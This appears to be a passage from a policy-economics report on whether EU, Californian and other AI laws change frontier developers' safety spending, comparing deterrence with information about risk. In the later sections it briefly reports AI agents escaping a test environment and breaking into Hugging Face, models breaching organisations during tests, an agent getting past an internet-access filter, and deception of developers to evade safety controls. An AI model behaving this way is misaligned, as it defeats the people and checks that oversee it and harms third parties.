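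The developers also watch each other, hire from each other and react to the same accidents, so six companies provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. Researchers can get more observations by studying decisions inside each company, such as how much testing each model received. But fifty releases by one developer still reflect the decisions of the same few executives, so they can't show how a different company would respond.

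Internal documents might help more than extra statistics. A budget proposal from the week after a vote may cite the possible fine, which would suggest deterrence, or testimony that was new to the safety team, which would suggest information. Researchers should compare such proposals with ones written before the rule. However, staff write what they think will persuade their managers, and lawyers may discourage anyone from writing down a high estimate of risk.

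### What counts as safety investment

Researchers also need to know how much a developer spends on safety, which is hard to find out. The 2019 survey of American managers, for example, had no budget category for safety. Comparable yearly figures for frontier developers appear scarce for every measure below.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People assigned to safety work | A company can relabel existing jobs, and one expert may do more than ten new recruits |
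| Computing power | Resources for testing models and safety research | The same experiment may improve safety and performance, and the price of computing changes |
| Publications | Research that outsiders can read | Papers appear months after the work, and companies may keep sensitive results secret |
| Testing time | Effort before a particular release | Automated tests can do more work in fewer days |
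| Delay | Revenue that a developer gives up for safety | Outsiders rarely know the planned release date or the reason for missing it |

Staff numbers are probably the easiest to collect, from job advertisements and professional profiles. But if a company with 100 safety staff moves 20 product engineers into the safety department without changing their work, its safety staff grows by 20% while its safety investment stays the same. A rule that requires companies to report their safety staff would encourage them to do this.

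Researchers also have to choose whether to measure total safety investment or its share of a developer's resources. If a developer triples its computing power and doubles the amount it uses for safety, the total rises but the share falls by a third. The total is the right measure of whether the developer does more than before. The share may better show whether safety work is keeping up with the models, since larger models may need more testing.

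Delay may cost a developer more than all the other measures combined. If a model would earn $10 million a week, holding it back for two weeks could cost $20 million, more than twice the original developer's safety budget. The cost may be lower if customers wait, or higher if they sign long contracts with a rival. A delay is also little evidence of what a developer has learned about risk unless the developer chose it, which Anthropic did not when the federal government forced a suspension on it in 2026.

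Publications are the weakest of the five measures of how a developer responds to a rule. A paper published a month after a vote usually reports work that began long before the vote, and a developer that becomes more worried about a danger may publish less about it. The most useful records for studying a particular law would be staff hours, computing use and planned release dates for each model, starting well before legislators took up the bill. Developers hold most of these records, so researchers would need their cooperation or a legal right to see them.

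## What recent AI laws show

Since 2024, governments have enacted, vetoed, postponed and revoked rules on advanced AI. Some of these decisions are close to natural experiments, because they imposed a duty before its penalty took effect or removed a rule. Public records show how lawmakers voted and what developers signed or published afterwards, but rarely what developers spent. Researchers therefore have to judge investment from signatures, safety policies and pauses in training, even though a company can sign a document without hiring any safety researchers.

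### A year of EU duties without fines

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2025 these developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

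artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the spending model, an expected penalty of $600 million after an accident would raise the original developer's safety spending only from $9 million to $9.3 million.

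Developers may fear the Commission's other powers more than its fines. The Commission's AI Office can require a company to take a model off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If a quarter of that €20 billion came from the EU, losing those sales for just over six weeks would cost as much as the largest possible fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

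Developers knew that enforcement was coming. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (July 2025) reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Anything a developer did in the year before fines were possible may therefore have been preparation for them.

Developers responded most visibly by signing the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed by 1 August, the day before the duties applied. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

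The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove their compliance another way. A developer would want both even if it thought its models were harmless. The number of signatories doesn't seem to have grown as the date for fines approached. A later version of the Commission's list has 21 full signatories plus xAI, although the Commission warns that new names can take time to appear.

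Meta and Anthropic could read the same Act and faced the same maximum fine as a percentage of revenue, so neither the fine nor the Act's information about risk can explain why Anthropic signed and Meta didn't. Meta may be doing as much safety work as the signatories, because it has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs.

xAI accepted the chapter on safety but rejected those on transparency and copyright. The same maximum fine applies to the duties in all three, so the fine can't explain the choice. xAI's managers may have taken catastrophic risks seriously, or they may simply have found the copyright chapter more expensive, and we can't tell which from the signature.

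Other companies did very little. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the recipients had still not published detailed summaries of their training data. Some may have had only older models, for which enforcement begins in 2027. But a summary takes fairly little work to write, and a year of legal duty without fines had not led these companies to write one. This is evidence against the idea that companies obey rules simply because they are the law, but not against the informational effect, because a duty to summarise training data gives a developer no reason to think its models more dangerous.

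### Why August 2026 is hard to interpret

The fines began in August 2026, just after the most serious AI accidents so far, which made their start a poor test of deterrence. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Soares. If a developer spent more on safety that August, nobody outside the company could tell whether it did so for fear of a fine from the Commission or of another accident.

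Legislators set the timetable in 2024, so the start of enforcement did not reflect a new judgement about danger. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But this was a warning, and a developer would give it less weight than a new rule.

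Developers might learn more from what the AI Office does next. Some of its August requests asked developers of advanced models about their security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In December 2026, Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests reveal what the office expects of developers. That information is mostly about enforcement, so it would affect safety investment by changing the penalty developers expect. The office's panel of 60 independent scientists can also issue alerts about models that may pose large-scale risks. An alert about a particular danger, with fines unchanged, would isolate the effect of information about risk much better than anything that happened in the first year.

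### California's veto and its second attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to report on how the state should regulate frontier AI. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The penalties for SB 1047 come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the votes come from Bustamante and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

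| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
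| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

SB 1047's penalty for a first offence could have reached $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. In the spending model, a penalty of that size would add only about $50,000 to the original developer's $9 million of spending, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A penalty of $1 million would add about $500. SB 1047 also let the attorney general seek damages, which could have been far larger. SB 53's penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, whether or not any harm results, so they mainly give it a reason to keep up with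 the paperwork.

A law with such small penalties is a promising place to look for the informational effect, as long as lawmakers knew something that developers didn't.

### What California's lawmakers knew

SB 53 opens with cautious findings by the legislators, who refer to "concern" that advanced AI "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They give no probability, so a developer can't compare its own estimate with theirs.

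The findings cite hearing testimony and the experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. Much of the new evidence came from developers. OpenAI had rated its models' risk as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards, and Google had reported that one of its models had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

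These companies could learn nothing about their own models from a law based on documents they had written themselves. They could already learn about each other's models from the results all three had published months before the vote. The experts also cited public outside work, including a finding that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists. The vote could still show that legislators took the evidence seriously.

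The legislators acknowledged that developers knew more than they did. In their findings, they complained of inconsistent reporting and called for mandatory reports that would give the government timely and accurate information. A legislator could support mandatory reporting while thinking that a catastrophe was unlikely, since finding out takes little effort. SB 1047 would have required much more of developers, so a vote for it was probably better evidence that a legislator was worried about a catastrophe.

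The vote counts are no more helpful as evidence of risk. If every member of the Assembly had voted on independent evidence that was right 55% of the time, the 48–16 vote for SB 1047 should have raised a developer's belief that the risk was serious from 20% to 99.4%, and the 59–7 vote for SB 53 should have raised it from 20% to 99.99%. A sensible developer would not update that much, because the votes may not have been independent. Both of SB 53's sponsors were Democrats, and their party holds large majorities in both houses. If most of the yes votes came from one party following its leaders, together they may be worth only as much evidence as one independent vote, which should raise the developer's belief from 20% to just 23%.

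The milder bill also won by more in the Assembly, which suggests that the margin depended on how much each bill required as well as on how dangerous legislators thought AI was. In the Senate, SB 53 passed 37–0 in May 2025 but only 29–8 in September. Between the two votes, the Assembly weakened the bill and the experts reported stronger evidence of danger. If senators had been voting on the danger alone, the bill should have gained support.

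Developers shouldn't have taken the weakening of the bill as reassurance either, since none of the changes followed from a discovery that AI was safer than legislators had thought. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million.

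### What the veto conveyed

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted the rules to rest on better evidence about what AI can do. A developer that looked only at the veto, and not at these reasons, might have concluded that the governor saw little danger.

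The message therefore gave developers almost no reason to lower their estimates of the risk. If anything, it gave developers of small, specialised models a reason to raise theirs. But the veto did remove the prospect of SB 1047's penalties and audits. If developers had cut their safety budgets right afterwards, the loss of that deterrent would have explained the cuts better than any new information about risk. No published budget figures show whether they did.

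### Safety frameworks before and after

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how a developer will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model fails. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. By the time legislators wrote SB 53, they could state that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law mostly required those companies to do what they were already doing, so it can't have caused them to start.

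Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, and one that makes a significant change to it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The first rule makes promises more reliable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A developer that once wrote "we will pause" might now write "we will consider pausing" and spend no less on safety than before. Researchers who compare frameworks from before and after the law could easily mistake this legal caution for a change in the developer's view of the danger. The published justifications may help them tell the two apart, at least when the developer is frank.

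SB 53 could also inform developers later, through the incident reports it requires. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report, without naming the companies. This is close to the pooling of evidence that makes the informational effect most likely with AI. But near misses matter most for that purpose, and SB 53 covers few of them because legislators narrowed most of its categories to incidents that cause actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

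The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it seems to count under SB 53 only if it fits that exception. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Developers might therefore have learned more about what was going wrong at other companies under SB 1047, which was vetoed, than under SB 53. The EU had a similar problem. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

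### New York and Illinois

Other states have since followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer might conclude from these laws that two more legislatures looked at the risk and were worried by it.

They don't deserve that much weight. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that both states were already considering bills on safety protocols and audits, so their legislators hadn't waited for SB 53 to pass. But they had access to the same developers' reports and international reviews as California's. The experts had also urged states to align their rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. California's bill also drew on the EU's AI Act, according to the Assembly committee.

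The Illinois law is the better evidence of an independent judgement. Illinois kept the audits that California dropped from SB 53 under pressure from opponents, so its legislators must at least have weighed the question again. They may have concluded that the danger was greater, or just that they couldn't trust developers' own reports. Neither law's main effects will be visible until 2027 or later.

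### Reversals and promises without penalties

If developers treat new rules as a sign of danger, they should worry less when a government withdraws one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Developers did not visibly relax after the revocation. Four months later, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The company was responding to its own tests. This is weak evidence against the informational effect, however, because the revocation gave developers no new information about risk. Trump had promised it during his campaign and issued it on his first day in office, too soon to have investigated the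 risk, so even a developer following Bayes' rule should have ignored it. The EU's duties were also due to begin that August, which gave Anthropic legal reasons to be careful regardless of US policy.

The EU also retreated when it amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The reasons seem to have been partly administrative. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

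The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over such images made with its Grok chatbot. Lawmakers relaxed one set of rules and tightened another in the same package. They left the duties on the most advanced models in place, so frontier developers had no reason to conclude that lawmakers had become less worried about catastrophe. A company that sells hiring software could reasonably delay its compliance work, but only because the penalties would apply later.

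The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest example of safety commitments without legal penalties. NDTV Profit reported that Trump had signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no one can enforce these commitments in court. If the companies now spend more on safety than they otherwise would have, legal penalties for breaking the accord can't be the reason.

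But the companies chose to sign the accord, and a company usually agrees to what it is already willing to do. The accord also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when they all had other reasons to be careful. The companies could learn little about danger from it, because the president had insisted he would not "stifle" AI and they knew far more about their models than he did.

Meta signed an accord that nobody can enforce but refused to sign the EU's code, which is tied to a law with large fines. This is what one would expect if a company signs agreements when breaking them has few consequences. But the code also covers copyright, so Meta may have had objections unrelated to safety.

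### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. By then the EU's duties had been in force for six months and California's for nearly two. If each new law had made Anthropic more worried, and worry alone decided its policy, the company should have strengthened the promise.

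The simplest explanation is competition, as in the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to delay a release. Anthropic may have thought the danger was as great as ever but decided that pausing while its competitors continued wouldn't reduce it.

SB 53's ban on breaking a published framework may have played a small part in Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise, but a $1 million penalty is trivial compared with the cost of a pause. The weaker promise doesn't prove that Anthropic spent less on safety. It does show that several new laws together were not enough to preserve the industry's best-known voluntary commitment.

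### What developers did after their own accidents

The accidents of summer 2026 had much quicker effects. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of the month that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that within days the company had again paused the training of its most capable models.

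Pauses like these are expensive for a frontier developer, and outsiders have not seen a voluntary response of this size to any AI law enacted so far. Developers appear to respond much more to their own accidents than to lawmakers' opinions.

Suppose a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is five times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is minor. By Bayes' rule, a developer that had put the chance of serious risk at 20% should raise its estimate to 56%, and in the spending model its budget would rise from $9 million to $12.7 million. The developer should learn almost as much from the break-in as from the vote of 101 independent legislators. An accident also shows which safeguard failed, so the developer knows what to spend the money on. Accidents come as a surprise, whereas developers can usually expect a law for months before it passes.

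Still, the comparison overstates how much developers learned from experience. A company whose AI agents are breaking into other people's computers has to stop them whether or not it has changed its mind about the wider danger. Developers also had more to lose from another accident, since customers, victims and regulators were all watching, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August, during these events. Part of the response was therefore probably due to deterrence.

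The pauses may also have been short because the companies learned something narrow. If OpenAI concluded only that its test environments leaked, it could fix them and carry on without thinking its models any more likely to help someone build a weapon. More spending on protection against biological misuse would suggest a broader change of view, as would extra precautions at developers that had no break-in. Public records don't yet show whether either has happened.

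Laws and accidents partly overlap as sources of information, because lawmakers respond to accidents too. Soares reports that US lawmakers reacted to the Hugging Face break-in by proposing that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. If such a bill passed, OpenAI's rivals could learn about the danger from it only if the lawmakers had seen evidence that OpenAI hadn't published.
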